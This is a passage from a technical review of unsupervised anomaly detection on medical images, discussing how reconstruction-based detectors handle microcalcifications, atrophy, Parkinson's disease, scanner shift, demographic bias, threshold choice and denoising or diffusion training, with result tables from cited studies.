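These gains were all measured on simulated disease, which dims healthy scans without changing the anatomy. In real patients, whose brains also shrink, the differences between Senellart's versions disappeared.

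### Mammograms: specks smaller than the blur

Microcalcifications are tiny calcium deposits that appear as white specks on a mammogram, and a cluster of them can be an early sign of breast cancer. The method misses them because they are small. The blind spot around average brightness is not the cause, since they are bright.

Many networks receive a shrunken image. Shrinking a mammogram twelvefold in each direction averages each block of 144 pixels into one. A speck 3 pixels wide covers 9 of those pixels, so a contrast of 0.40 falls to 0.025 before the image reaches the network.

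At full resolution, a network with a narrow bottleneck would probably not reproduce the specks, so claim 2 would hold. But it would not reproduce the fine strands and grains of normal breast tissue either. Claim 1 would then fail at the scale of the specks, and their errors would be a few among thousands. In *MammoDiff*, Nasayreh, Osman and colleagues (2026) give this as the reason earlier reconstruction methods struggled with microcalcifications and with masses that have unclear borders. A network that reproduced fine detail would avoid the background errors, but it might reproduce the specks too.

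Nasayreh and colleagues tested a diffusion model on 3,013 mammograms from 806 patients at a cancer center in Jordan. Unlike an autoencoder trained only on normal images, it was trained on both normal and malignant mammograms, each with one label for the whole image. The program adds noise to a mammogram, then removes it while a classifier guides the result toward a healthy image. The score is the average absolute difference between the input and the output.

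The program's AUROC on 304 test images was 0.725, compared with 0.810 for an ordinary supervised classifier. At the threshold that best balanced false positives and false negatives, it missed 61 of 153 malignant cases. Nasayreh and colleagues say the program is not fit for clinical use.

The classifier rated the reconstruction as healthier than the original for 94.8% of malignant mammograms, but also for 87.4% of normal ones. The AUROC covers all cancers together, so it does not show how many of the missed cases were microcalcifications. The result is indirect evidence about autoencoders, because the model is of a different type and had more information in training, although subtraction still missed about two cancers in five.

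### Atrophy: the wrong shape in normal colors

Atrophy is the loss of brain tissue. The cortex thins, structures such as the hippocampus shrink, and the fluid-filled ventricles expand to fill the space. Every pixel still shows ordinary tissue or fluid, so a brightness threshold does not detect the atrophy.

In principle, a pixel difference can detect a change of shape. Suppose a patient's ventricle has widened from 4 pixels to 6 on a T1 scan where tissue has a brightness of 0.60 and fluid 0.10. If the network reconstructed it at the old width, two pixels would each have a residual of 0.50.

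But a network that copies healthy ventricles of every size also copies the patient's, so claim 2 fails and the residual is zero. A network that always draws the average width of 4 pixels would mark the patient's ventricles, but it would also mark those of a healthy person whose ventricles have always been 6 pixels wide, so claim 1 fails.

A thinner cortex is even harder to detect. If its border moves by 0.3 mm in a scan with 1 mm pixels, and the intensities on either side differ by 0.50, one row of pixels changes by about 0.3 × 0.50 = 0.15. The autoencoder causes the same error when it reconstructs a healthy fold slightly out of place, so the thinning does not stand out.

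In *Generalizing Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2023), Bercea, Wiestler and colleagues tested several networks on T1 slices with 171 local abnormalities that experts had marked with boxes. They set each network's threshold so that it wrongly marked at most 5% of pixels in normal scans, and counted an abnormality as found if the network marked at least a tenth of its box. A plain autoencoder with a spatial code found 21, a variational autoencoder 79 and a denoising autoencoder 90.

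The denoising network found only 31% of the enlarged ventricles, because a large ventricle does not resemble the noise the network was trained to remove, so the network leaves it in place. The reversed autoencoder, the paper's own design, found all the enlarged ventricles and 147 of the 171 abnormalities. This design combines adversarial training with a loss that trains the encoder to produce similar features for a scan and its reconstruction at several levels of detail.

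The comparison does not show what helped, since the reversed autoencoder also used a different score. That score equalizes the brightness of both images and multiplies their difference by a measure of perceptual difference. Without the equalization, the autoencoder found 11 of 18 cases of edema (swelling) instead of 16. Marking a tenth of a box is also a lenient standard, and a strip marked along the border of an enlarged ventricle could meet it.

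Another approach measures the change of shape directly. *Unsupervised Analysis of Alzheimer's Disease Signatures using 3D Deformable Autoencoders* (Avci, Chan and colleagues, 2024) extends the deformable network from the chest X-ray work to whole T1 scans. A tightly constrained deformation first improves the healthy reconstruction, which the method subtracts from the scan as usual. A second, loosely constrained deformation then bends the healthy reconstruction toward the patient's scan, and the method treats the amount of bending as evidence of disease.

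The program looks for places where the second deformation folds over itself. In one dimension, suppose it sends the points 1, 2, 3 and 4 to 1.0, 2.4, 2.1 and 4.0. Points 2 and 3 have swapped order, so the local slope is −0.3. In three dimensions, the determinant of the Jacobian matrix $J_\Phi$ plays the part of the slope. It gives the local change in volume, and a negative value means a fold. The anomaly map is

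$$\lvert x - \hat{x} \rvert \times \max(0, -\det J_\Phi)$$

Avci and colleagues trained on 760 healthy people and tested on 200 patients with Alzheimer's disease and 215 healthy people. The AUROC was 0.77 for the residual alone, 0.79 for the folds alone and 0.80 for the product of the two. An adversarial autoencoder without deformation reached 0.74. The folds therefore distinguished patients from healthy people about as well as the residual did, without using any difference in brightness.

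The average score in the left hippocampus was 0.282 for patients and 0.108 for healthy people, which fits what is known about the disease. But the standard deviations were 0.495 and 0.193, which means many patients scored like healthy people. The formula also misses milder shrinkage. The map shows nothing where the deformation halves the volume of some tissue, which gives a determinant of 0.5.

### Early Parkinson's disease

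When Parkinson's disease is diagnosed, the changes it causes are barely visible, if at all, on standard brain MRI. Experts can't outline them, so researchers can only test whether anomaly scores separate patients from healthy people.

In *Patch vs. global image-based unsupervised anomaly detection in MR brain scans*, Muñoz-Ramírez, Pinon and colleagues (2021) used diffusion MRI, which measures how water moves through tissue. They trained one autoencoder on whole slices and another on patches of 15 × 15 pixels, using 41 healthy people each time. A voxel counted as abnormal if its reconstruction error exceeded a high percentile of the errors in healthy people, such as the 98th. Each patient's score was the share of brain voxels that counted as abnormal.

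They reported the geometric mean of sensitivity and specificity, $\sqrt{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{specificity}}$, at the best threshold. It averaged 66.9% for patches and 65.3% for whole slices over ten splits of the healthy people. The standard deviations were 5.8 and 7.5 points, so the data do not show that patches are better. Each test included only 15 healthy people, and choosing the best threshold on so few would lift the geometric mean somewhat above 50% even for random scores.

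Pinon, Dojat and colleagues (2023), in *Brain subtle anomaly detection based on auto-encoders latent space analysis*, asked whether the latent vector contains information that the reconstruction error misses. They added T1 scans and compared the reconstruction error with two scores computed from the latent vectors of patches. One score is how far a new vector falls outside a boundary drawn around the vectors of healthy patches. The other is how poorly a new vector matches a mixture of distributions fitted to those healthy vectors.

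All three scores had a median of about 0.65 over the whole brain, and the latent scores did not beat the reconstruction error. In the small deep structures that the disease is known to affect, results fell to between 0.5 and 0.6, and sometimes lower. Scoring the latent vector was clearly better in the chest X-ray study but not here, so it is not a general remedy for subtle disease.

Two supervised networks whose training data included patients scored only 0.55 to 0.6. Pinon and colleagues think this shows that the task is very hard. The low scores may also reflect the amount of training data, because each supervised network learned from only about 60 people, whereas the autoencoder learned from about a million patches.

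Without a map of the true changes, these studies cannot show whether the network copies the altered tissue or corrects it by less than its ordinary errors. Research on epilepsy, where the lesion is often just as hard to see, has also moved away from reconstruction error. *GAN-based synthetic FDG PET images from T1 brain MRI* (2025) cites the limits of reconstruction error for subtle abnormalities and instead scores the latent vectors of paired MRI and PET patches.

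## Why healthy scans can score as abnormal, and how thresholds are set

The reconstruction error measures how much a scan differs from the images the network can produce. Disease can increase the error, but so can a different scanner, an older brain or an unusual head position, and because the error is a single number, it does not show the cause. When a healthy scan has a large error, claim 1 fails and the result is a false alarm.

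The same finding can be normal in one person and abnormal in another. *A review of deep learning-based Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in brain MRI* (Behrendt, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of enlarged ventricles, which are common in old age but may indicate disease in a young patient. A network trained only on young people will tend to flag healthy older people, while one trained on all ages will also reproduce a young patient's enlarged ventricles.

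### A change of scanner

In *The OOD Blind Spot of Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, Heer, Postels and colleagues (2021) trained a variational autoencoder on T2 scans of 653 healthy adults from CamCAN, a British study of aging. They tested it on T2 scans from BraTS, which came from different scanners with different settings, and scored each slice by its average reconstruction error.

| Slices expected to score higher | Slices expected to score lower | AUROC |
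|---|---|---|
| BraTS, no tumor | Healthy CamCAN | 0.84 |
| BraTS, tumor | Healthy CamCAN | 0.92 |
| BraTS, tumor | Healthy CamCAN and tumor-free BraTS together | 0.72 |

The error therefore separated the two collections better than it separated diseased slices from healthy ones. Even the 0.72 overstates how well the error detects tumors within one collection. An AUROC against a mixed group is the average of the AUROCs against its parts, weighted by their size. Since the AUROC for tumor slices is 0.92 against the CamCAN slices, it must be below 0.72 against tumor-free slices from their own collection. If the two healthy groups were equally large, it would be 0.52, hardly better than guessing.

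The scanner may not explain all of the 0.84. The tumor-free BraTS slices come from people with tumors, whose brains may be distorted even where no tumor is visible, and the people in the two collections may also differ in age.

Heer and colleagues tried to reduce the difference by adjusting every scan's brightness distribution to match that of one CamCAN volunteer. The AUROC between the two healthy groups stayed about the same, at 0.85, and the AUROC for tumors rose only from 0.72 to 0.74. Flipping the adjusted BraTS scans left to right barely changed the tumor AUROC (0.73), probably because the two halves of the brain look alike, but flipping them vertically lowered it to 0.59. An upside-down brain looks unlike the training scans, so the network makes large errors all over it, and a tumor adds relatively little error.

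### Trying to separate disease from a new scanner

A tumor should produce large errors in one place, while a new scanner should produce moderate errors everywhere. Heer and colleagues tried to measure this with the entropy of the residual map. They rescaled the $n$ residuals inside the brain so that they add up to 1, then calculated

$$H(r) = -\frac{1}{\ln n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} r_j \ln r_j$$

The result is 1 if every pixel has the same residual and close to 0 if one pixel has nearly all of the total residual. With four pixels, residuals of 0.25 each give an entropy of 1, and residuals of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give 0.12.

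Entropy separated tumor slices from healthy ones less well than the plain error did, with an AUROC of 0.65 compared with 0.72, and it fell to 0.53 on vertically flipped scans. Heer and colleagues leave the reason open. One likely problem is that reconstruction errors on healthy scans are already concentrated at the edges between tissues, while a large tumor spreads its error over many pixels. These results do not support Behrendt and colleagues' description of the strategy as promising.

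Another approach is to reject unfamiliar scans before looking for disease. Heer and colleagues recommend training several networks and using a score that penalizes disagreement between them. This score separated BraTS from CamCAN with an AUROC of 0.91. But the AUROC was 0.98 for BraTS slices with tumors and only 0.84 for those without, so a filter based on the score would tend to reject the scans showing the most disease first.

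### Healthy controls from another source

Collections such as BraTS include no healthy people, so researchers often take healthy test scans from elsewhere. Bercea, Puyol-Antón and colleagues (2023), in *Bias in Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Brain MRI*, measured how much this changes the results. They trained a variational autoencoder on scans of 434 healthy white women taken on Siemens scanners, then tested it on patients with Alzheimer's disease who differed from that group in one respect at a time. The table gives the AUROC for two choices of healthy test scans.

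| Patients | Number of patient scans | Healthy scans like the training set | Healthy scans from the patients' own group |
|---|---|---|---|
| White women, Siemens | 131 | 0.646 | 0.646 |
| White men, Siemens | 188 | 0.867 | 0.617 |
| White women, Philips | 73 | 0.503 | 0.547 |
| White women, GE | 36 | 0.602 | 0.646 |
| Black women, Siemens | 16 | 0.555 | 0.564 |
| Asian women, Siemens | 8 | 0.651 | 0.736 |

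When the healthy scans were all of women, the network seemed to detect Alzheimer's disease in men very well, but most of that success came from detecting that the scans were of men. Healthy men also had larger reconstruction errors than the women in the training set, and the AUROC fell to 0.617 when the men with Alzheimer's were compared with healthy men instead.

Suppose healthy people have an average score of 1.00 at hospital A and 1.10 at hospital B, with a standard deviation of 0.10 at both. If the healthy test scans come from A and the patients' scans from B, the AUROC is 0.76 even if the disease has no effect on the score.

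A different scanner can also lower the reconstruction error. Patients scanned on Philips machines were harder to distinguish from Siemens controls than from Philips controls, which suggests that the network made smaller errors on Philips scans.

Bercea and colleagues also report drops in average precision, such as from 0.648 for the original group to 0.384 for men with male controls. Scoring scans at random gives an average precision equal to the share of patients in the test set, which was 52% in the original group and 28% among the men. Much of the drop they treat as bias therefore comes from the mix of people tested. The results for Black and Asian women come from 16 and 8 patient scans, too few to establish how well the method works for either group.

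Age, ventricle size, hippocampus size and total brain volume did not fully explain the larger errors in men. Some of these were correlated with the error, but men had larger errors than women even at the same values, so the main cause remains unknown.

Age can inflate a result in the same way. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in 3D Brain MRI using Deep Learning* (2022) trained a network to predict a person's age as well as reconstruct the scan, which raised the AUROC for tumor patients from 0.844 to 0.926. But the healthy group averaged 45 years old and the patients 60. If ages in both groups follow a bell curve, age alone would give an AUROC of about 0.76. Nobody has shown that the network relied on this difference, but the test results don't rule it out.

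### Eight methods tested on the same scans

The largest controlled comparison is the December 2025 benchmark by Frotscher and colleagues. They trained each method on 2,976 T1 scans and, separately, on 2,972 T2 scans of healthy people aged 6 to 89, from six scanners. That is about 461,000 slices. The test set had 2,221 T1 scans and 1,262 T2 scans. The number of methods is given as six in the paper's text, but its results tables list eight.

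The researchers chose one threshold per method and scan type, using 92 separate scans that included every type of lesion in the test. The table shows the Dice scores at those thresholds, averaged over patients.

| Method | Tumors, T2 | Tumors, T1 | Strokes, familiar scanners | Strokes, new scanners | Multiple sclerosis, T2 | White matter lesions, T1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disyre | 0.645 | 0.264 | 0.432 | 0.384 | 0.172 | 0.109 |
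| ANDi | 0.425 | 0.232 | 0.281 | 0.209 | 0.104 | 0.052 |
| FAE | 0.467 | 0.437 | 0.183 | 0.166 | 0.031 | 0.016 |
| UniAD | 0.381 | 0.239 | 0.178 | 0.178 | 0.055 | 0.044 |
| PatchCore | 0.372 | 0.321 | 0.148 | 0.149 | 0.015 | 0.049 |
| Reverse Distillation | 0.283 | 0.231 | 0.117 | 0.130 | 0.035 | 0.027 |
| IterMask | 0.257 | 0.297 | 0.113 | 0.090 | 0.015 | 0.036 |
| RIAD | 0.236 | 0.161 | 0.081 | 0.097 | 0.050 | 0.042 |

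Frotscher and colleagues rank Disyre first overall, followed by ANDi and FAE. Disyre learns to repair artificial lesions, ANDi is a diffusion model, and FAE reconstructs features from a pretrained network. None of the eight methods is a plain autoencoder, but all learn what is normal from healthy scans.

No method was best for every type of scan and lesion. Disyre led on tumors in T2 scans but was well behind FAE on tumors in T1 scans, where they have little contrast. Every method did badly on the small lesions of multiple sclerosis and on white matter lesions.

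Some of the gap between large and small lesions comes from the Dice score itself. If a method marks a spherical lesion one voxel too wide on every side, the Dice score is 0.90 for a lesion with a radius of 15 voxels and 0.59 for one with a radius of 3. Behrendt and colleagues warn about this effect.

To separate the effect of the scanner from that of lesion size, Frotscher and colleagues divided the stroke patients into four groups by total lesion volume and compared familiar and new scanners within each group. Among patients with the largest lesion volumes, three of the four reconstruction methods, including Disyre and ANDi, scored significantly lower on new scanners. Methods that compare image features were mostly unaffected, apart from FAE. Among patients with small lesion volumes, the gap between scanners was smaller, probably because scores were already low and had little room to fall.

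### False alarms in healthy people

Frotscher and colleagues applied the same thresholds to three groups of healthy people. The first group's scans came from scanners with a weaker magnet (1.5 tesla), which were rare in the training set and gave poorer images. The second group had 3-tesla scans, some of which probably came from scanners or settings not in the training data. The third group's scans resembled the training data. The table gives the percentage of voxels that each method wrongly marked as abnormal on T1 scans.

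| Method | 1.5 tesla | 3 tesla, other hospitals | Similar to training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disyre | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| ANDi | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.38 |
| UniAD | 1.12 | 1.01 | 0.66 |
| FAE | 1.44 | 1.23 | 0.22 |
| PatchCore | 1.84 | 0.47 | 0.03 |
| Reverse Distillation | 7.95 | 3.16 | 1.29 |
| RIAD | 12.3 | 10.6 | 8.3 |
| IterMask | 16.0 | 14.2 | 1.7 |

PatchCore had the fewest false alarms on familiar scans, equivalent to about 450 wrongly marked voxels in a brain of 1.4 million. On 1.5-tesla scans it had almost 60 times as many, or about 26,000. The groups may also differ in age and sex, so the scanner may not be the only cause.

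In a separate group of 725 healthy older people, all eight methods marked more voxels as abnormal with increasing age, and more in men than in women. FAE, for example, marked 1.05% of voxels in men and 0.60% in women on T1 scans. The gap was smaller for the methods that detected lesions best, such as Disyre (0.14% and 0.10%). In tumor patients, age significantly affected the Dice score only for UniAD. Age therefore mainly affects results in healthy people, whom most published tests don't include.

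More training data did little to reduce these errors. When the researchers trained on only 92 T1 scans, false alarms stayed about the same for all but two of the retrained methods. They measured this only on healthy scans that resembled the training data, so the experiment does not show whether adding scans from more hospitals would reduce false alarms on unfamiliar scanners, where extra data seem most likely to help.

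### Which groups the training set contains

Meissen, Breuer and colleagues (2024), in *(Predictable) performance bias in unsupervised anomaly detection*, tested the effect of the training mix using FAE on three large collections of chest X-rays. They varied the share of men, older people or white patients among the healthy training images from 0% to 100% and kept the total number of images constant.

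The ordinary AUROC for each group is unsuitable because it compares a group's diseased members only with its own healthy members. It can stay high even if everyone in the group scores too high, which matters because a hospital would normally apply one threshold to everyone. Subgroup AUROC instead combines, at every possible threshold, the share of all diseased patients who are flagged with the share of one group's healthy members who are flagged. A group whose healthy members score high therefore gets a low value.

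A group's subgroup AUROC rose almost linearly with its share of the training set. Changing the training set from no men to only men raised subgroup AUROC by about 0.05 for men and lowered it by about 0.09 for women. Developers can therefore train on the two extreme mixes and estimate the results in between. In the paper's tests, these estimates were off by about 0.006 on average for age and sex, and by slightly less for race. The relationship was much weaker for white patients than for the other groups.

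Training on equal numbers from each group did not produce equal results. One collection gave 0.71 for men and 0.60 for women, and another gave 0.73 for young patients and 0.63 for old ones. Across three collections, results for men and women were closest when the training sets were 70%, 80% and 100% female. In one hospital's data, the disadvantages of sex and age added up, and the gap between men and women was 0.085 among older patients and 0.042 among younger ones.

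Meissen and colleagues suggest that some groups may be harder for the network to learn, but label errors could also contribute. A program extracted the diagnoses from radiologists' reports, and labels made this way are known to be least reliable for the oldest patients.

### A threshold chosen on the test set

Many papers report the best possible Dice score, which overstates how well a method would work in practice because the best threshold depends on the disease. Suppose one patient has lesions that cover 100 voxels and another has a tumor of 10,000 voxels. In each patient, a low threshold marks 90% of the abnormal voxels plus 300 healthy ones, and a high threshold marks 60% of the abnormal voxels plus 40 healthy ones. The high threshold gives the better Dice score for the lesions (0.60 versus 0.37), while the low threshold gives the better score for the tumor (0.93 versus 0.75).

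| Threshold | Dice, small lesions | Dice, large tumor |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.37 | 0.93 |
| High | 0.60 | 0.75 |

A paper that tests the two diseases separately would report 0.60 and 0.93, but no single threshold achieves both. A doctor who doesn't yet know what a patient has can't tell which threshold to use. In the Frotscher benchmark, PatchCore's Dice score for multiple sclerosis on T2 scans was 0.058 at the best threshold for the test set and 0.015 at the threshold chosen beforehand. For T2 tumors, it was 0.372 at both.

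Frotscher's fixed thresholds still depended on diseased scans, because the 92 scans used to choose them came from the same collections as the test patients. A developer who has only healthy scans can instead choose an acceptable false-alarm rate. Heer and colleagues counted every pixel marked in a healthy training image as a false alarm and searched for the threshold that gave the chosen rate. Healthy scans left out of training are better for this, because networks often reconstruct their own training images more accurately than new ones.

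Setting the threshold using only healthy scans can lower the Dice score. Behrendt and colleagues cite a study in which a threshold at the 98th percentile of the healthy errors gave a Dice score of 0.587, compared with 0.693 for a threshold tuned on diseased scans.

### The same threshold in three hospitals

A threshold that works at one hospital may not work at another. In the earlier example, healthy people at hospital A have an average score of 1.00 with a standard deviation of 0.10. We assume that disease adds 0.30 to the score. The developer sets the threshold at 1.16, which flags 5% of healthy people at hospital A. The scanner at hospital B adds 0.10 to everyone's score. The scanner at hospital C produces smoother images that are easier to reconstruct, which lowers every score by 0.10.

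| Hospital | Average, healthy | Average, diseased | Healthy people flagged | Patients flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 1.30 | 5% | 91% |
| B | 1.10 | 1.40 | 26% | 99% |
| C | 0.90 | 1.20 | 0.4% | 64% |

The AUROC is 0.98 in all three hospitals, because the patients still score higher than the healthy people by the same amount in each. A study that tested the detector separately in each hospital and reported only the AUROC would not reveal the problem.

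Each hospital could set its own threshold using its own healthy scans. With 100 scans, the false-alarm rate would typically end up within about 2 percentage points of the 5% target. Separate thresholds for men and women, and for older and younger people, would leave only 25 scans per group, and the typical error would double to about 4 points. Meissen and colleagues also object to separate thresholds because the number of groups multiplies as the data for each one shrink, and because the patient's group isn't always on record.

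### What counts as a healthy scan

Setting the threshold this way also requires scans that really are healthy. Frotscher and colleagues argue that tumor-free slices from tumor patients' scans hardly count as healthy. A network trained on them may learn to copy tissue that a tumor has displaced.

Lagogiannis and colleagues trained on healthy volunteers instead, and expected all test images to score higher because they came from different scanners. They reduced the effect on their results by taking both normal and abnormal test slices from patients. But a good detector might then correctly flag displaced tissue in a "normal" slice and have it counted as a false positive.

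Incomplete outlines cause the same problem. Behrendt and colleagues note that experts usually outline only the obvious lesion, and that some scans in a widely used stroke collection contain large dark artifacts that nobody has outlined. Some detections counted as false alarms in published results are therefore real abnormalities.

For chest X-rays, "healthy" often means only that a report mentions none of the conditions on a list. In CheXpert, a large American collection, the label "no finding" rules out just 12 conditions. Lagogiannis and colleagues used this label to choose their healthy training images but urge caution about it. They also could not rule out that their detectors found fluid around the lungs partly because some of the X-rays with fluid showed unusual positions or were badly corrupted.

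What counts as normal also depends on age, so one solution is to compare each patient only with healthy people of the same age. *BrainNorm* (2026) does this by matching each region of a scan against healthy templates for that age, using learned features instead of reconstructed pixels. This could flag large ventricles in a 25-year-old but accept them in an 80-year-old, if there are enough healthy scans at every age.

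### Screening where disease is rare

Disease is usually far more common in test sets than in screening programs. Half of the X-rays in the tests by Meissen and colleagues showed disease. If half of the people scanned at hospital A were sick, 95% of those flagged would have the disease. Suppose instead that each of the three hospitals screens 10,000 people, of whom 50 are sick.

| Hospital | Patients found | Patients missed | False alarms | Share of flagged people who are sick |
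|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 46 | 4 | 498 | 8% |
| B | 50 | 0 | 2,582 | 2% |
| C | 32 | 18 | 41 | 44% |

At hospital A, about eleven healthy people get an alarm for every patient the detector finds, although the detector and its threshold are the same as before. Meissen and colleagues list unnecessary tests and treatment, distress, and loss of trust in the system as harms of false alarms.

The people screened may also differ from those in the validation study. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Koch, Schürch and colleagues, 2022) describes tools that developers validate on all ages but doctors use mainly on older patients. Because false alarms become more common with age, such a tool would have a higher false-alarm rate in use than in validation, even on the same scanner.

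Staff at hospital B would soon notice that they were reviewing thousands of healthy scans. Hospital C has the fewest false alarms but misses 18 of its 50 patients, and nobody would notice these misses unless someone read a sample of the unflagged scans.

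## Changing the training task or the anomaly score

A better threshold cannot detect a lesion that the network has copied into its reconstruction. Some researchers have therefore changed the training task so that the network learns to remove disease as well as copy healthy tissue, which supports claim 2. Others have kept the training task and changed how they compare the scan with its reconstruction, which supports claim 3.

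### Learning to remove noise

A denoising autoencoder receives a damaged version of a healthy scan and learns to return the undamaged one. Kascenas, Sanchez and colleagues (2023), in *The role of noise in denoising models for anomaly detection in medical images*, add random noise $n$ of strength $\sigma$ to each training scan:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \sigma n$$

During training, the network receives the noisy scan $\tilde{x}$, and its loss is the squared difference between its output and the clean scan $x$. At test time, it receives the patient's scan without added noise. If a lesion resembles the training noise, the network removes it.

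When a network is trained to remove noise from its input, copying the input exactly no longer gives a low loss. The network therefore doesn't need a bottleneck, and Kascenas and colleagues add skip connections to theirs.

The kind of noise matters a great deal. Coarse noise starts as a grid of 16 × 16 random numbers, which is enlarged smoothly to the 128 × 128 pixels of the slice and shifted by a random amount. This gives soft blobs about 8 pixels (13 mm) wide. The table compares the average precision achieved with coarse noise, Gaussian noise, which changes each pixel independently, and simplex noise, which mixes patterns of several sizes. It covers tumors on MRI and bleeding, stroke damage and tumors on CT.

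| Training noise | Denoising, MRI | Diffusion, MRI | Denoising, CT | Diffusion, CT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.325 | 0.197 | 0.233 | 0.312 |
| Simplex | 0.723 | 0.464 | 0.611 | 0.623 |
| Coarse | 0.833 | 0.653 | 0.693 | 0.573 |

In a patch of 100 pixels, independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.20 changes the average brightness by only about 0.02, because the errors of single pixels mostly cancel out. The network can therefore recover the true brightness by averaging neighbors, without knowing what healthy tissue looks like. If a lesion makes the patch 0.30 brighter, averaging preserves the lesion too. Coarse noise shifts all 100 pixels together, so averaging does not remove it, and the network has to learn which brightness belongs at that place in a healthy brain.

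Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *FDP*, found that lesions on MRI consist mostly of gradual changes in brightness, with little fine detail. When they filtered the gradual changes out of tumor scans, the Dice score between the filtered scans and the lesion outlines soon fell below 0.1. In their comparison on T2 scans, a denoising autoencoder reached a Dice score of 0.569 with coarse noise and 0.374 with simplex noise.

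Kascenas and colleagues also tested whether the coarse noise favors lesions of one size. They put bright balls 5 to 50 mm wide into healthy CT scans, and noise from a 16 × 16 × 16 grid worked best across all sizes. But every ball was twice as bright as the tissue it replaced, so the test provides little evidence about faint lesions. The method also relies on disease appearing as a local blob that is too bright or too dark. Enlarged ventricles and an almost completely opaque lung do not fit this pattern, and denoising networks left both in place in the studies by Bercea's group.

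Denoising may also work poorly for small lesions. In *Patched Diffusion Models for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Brain MRI* (Behrendt, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2023), the denoising autoencoder had a third of the plain autoencoder's error on healthy scans, but its Dice score for multiple sclerosis on T2 was 0.036, about half the plain autoencoder's 0.071.

### Diffusion models and the noise level

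A diffusion model learns to remove noise of every strength, from barely visible to total. To find disease, the program adds noise to the patient's scan up to a chosen level $t$ and lets the model remove it. The noisy scan is

$$\tilde{x} = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\, x + \sqrt{1 - \alpha_t}\, n$$

where $\alpha_t$ falls from 1 (no noise) to 0 (nothing but noise). Here, unlike in a denoising autoencoder, the noise also covers the lesion at test time, and the model has to redraw what it can no longer see.

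Like the width of a bottleneck, the noise level limits how much information about the scan reaches the output. At $t = 0$, the model returns the scan unchanged. At the highest level, it generates a healthy brain unrelated to the patient's, so claim 1 fails. In the patched-diffusion study, tumor detection was best at level 400 out of 1,000 and worse at lower and higher levels. Developers can change the noise level without retraining the network, unlike the width of a bottleneck, but they still need diseased scans to choose the best level.

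How much a given noise level hides depends on the spatial scale of the noise. At $\alpha_t = 0.5$, a lesion's contrast falls from 0.30 to 0.21, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.71. If the noise is independent at each pixel, its average over a 100-pixel lesion has a standard deviation of only 0.07, so the lesion's contrast is still three times the noise. If the noise shifts the whole lesion up or down together, the contrast is less than a third of the noise. A large lesion therefore stays visible under pixelwise Gaussian noise at levels that already destroy healthy detail.

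Adding more noise also hides how bright the patient's tissue was. In *Guided Reconstruction with Conditioned Diffusion Models for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, Behrendt, Maack and colleagues (2023) give the model a 128-number summary of the noise-free scan, which is enough to convey local brightness but not fine structure. The reconstruction error on healthy scans fell by about a third, and the Dice score for tumors rose from 0.503 to 0.563. The summary acts as a narrow bottleneck that bypasses the noise, so information about a large lesion could still reach the reconstruction, though on these data the gap between the errors on tumors and on healthy tissue widened.

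Li and colleagues set a similar limit without adding noise. They keep the fine detail of the patient's scan and rebuild the gradual changes (the low frequencies) from 128 patterns learned on healthy scans, and then a generator redraws the image. Rebuilding the lowest 1% of the frequency range gave a Dice score of 0.395, compared with 0.527 for 10% and 0.418 for 30%. This filter would not change disease that shows only in fine detail, such as the specks on a mammogram.

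### Hiding part of the scan

Inpainting means filling a hole in an image from its surroundings. A network trained to do this on healthy scans learns to fill the hole with healthy tissue. The simplest version masks patches only during training, so at test time the lesion is visible and the network can reconstruct it from its own pixels. This version had no clear advantage over the plain autoencoder in Cai's comparison at equal width.

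Patched diffusion also hides parts of the patient's scan. It adds noise to one square of a slice, redraws that square using the intact rest of the slice, then repeats this for the other squares and joins the results. On tumors in T2 scans, this raised the Dice score from 0.407 for ordinary diffusion to 0.490. If a lesion extends beyond the square, its visible part may lead the model to reproduce the rest. Squares 60 pixels wide worked best in slices of 96 × 96 pixels, so each had to cover a large part of the brain.

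Two newer methods, PHANES and AutoDDPM, automatically choose which parts of an image to mask. A first pass marks suspicious areas, and a second pass redraws mainly those, which avoids unnecessary reconstruction errors in healthy tissue. If the first pass misses a lesion, the lesion is treated as healthy and stays in the image, so the method cannot detect it.

### Training on artificial lesions

Developers can add artificial lesions to healthy training scans instead of noise. Some networks learn to repair the altered scans. Others skip reconstruction and learn to mark the altered pixels directly, as a supervised detector does with real lesions. CutPaste copies a rectangle to another place in the same image. Poisson image interpolation seamlessly blends in a patch from another person's scan. AnatPaste puts its patches only inside the lungs of a chest X-ray.

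Disyre, a repair method of this kind, ranked first overall in Frotscher's benchmark. The developer can define explicitly what counts as abnormal, and a faint lesion does not have to leave a large brightness difference to be detected. But such a network may learn to detect only what resembles its training lesions, and Kascenas and colleagues name overfitting to them as the main risk.

The conditioned-diffusion study trained models on images of healthy volunteers using several of these tasks, then tested them all on the same four kinds of lesion. The table gives the best possible Dice scores.

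| Method | Tumors, T2 | Multiple sclerosis, T2 | Strokes, T1 | White matter lesions, T1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness threshold | 0.303 | 0.077 | 0.047 | 0.103 |
| Plain autoencoder | 0.360 | 0.097 | 0.140 | 0.073 |
| Denoising, coarse noise | 0.488 | 0.076 | 0.160 | 0.120 |
| Artificial lesions (Poisson) | 0.408 | 0.095 | 0.097 | 0.066 |
| Diffusion | 0.503 | 0.097 | 0.202 | 0.121 |
| Patched diffusion | 0.536 | 0.128 | 0.199 | 0.101 |
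| Conditioned diffusion | 0.563 | 0.140 | 0.242 | 0.116 |

Behrendt and colleagues also divided each network's error on lesions by its error on healthy tissue. For tumors, the ratio was 3.8 for the plain autoencoder and 7.2 for the denoising one. For multiple sclerosis, it fell from 3.3 to 2.7, so the denoising network reconstructed these lesions more faithfully, relative to the rest of the brain, than the plain one did. The new training tasks clearly helped with tumors, but no method did well on the small lesions, regardless of its training task.

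### Comparing structure or features instead of pixels

Other remedies leave the lesion in the reconstruction or take it out exactly as before, and only change what counts as a difference. Structural similarity (SSIM) compares small windows of two images by their average brightness, their contrast and how well their patterns line up. Take again the healthy row of 0.40, 0.50, 0.40, 0.50, its scrambled version and a version that is brighter throughout. (The SSIM values leave out small constants that prevent division by zero.)

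| Scan | Difference at each pixel | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Scrambled: 0.50, 0.40, 0.50, 0.40 | 0.10 | −1.00 |
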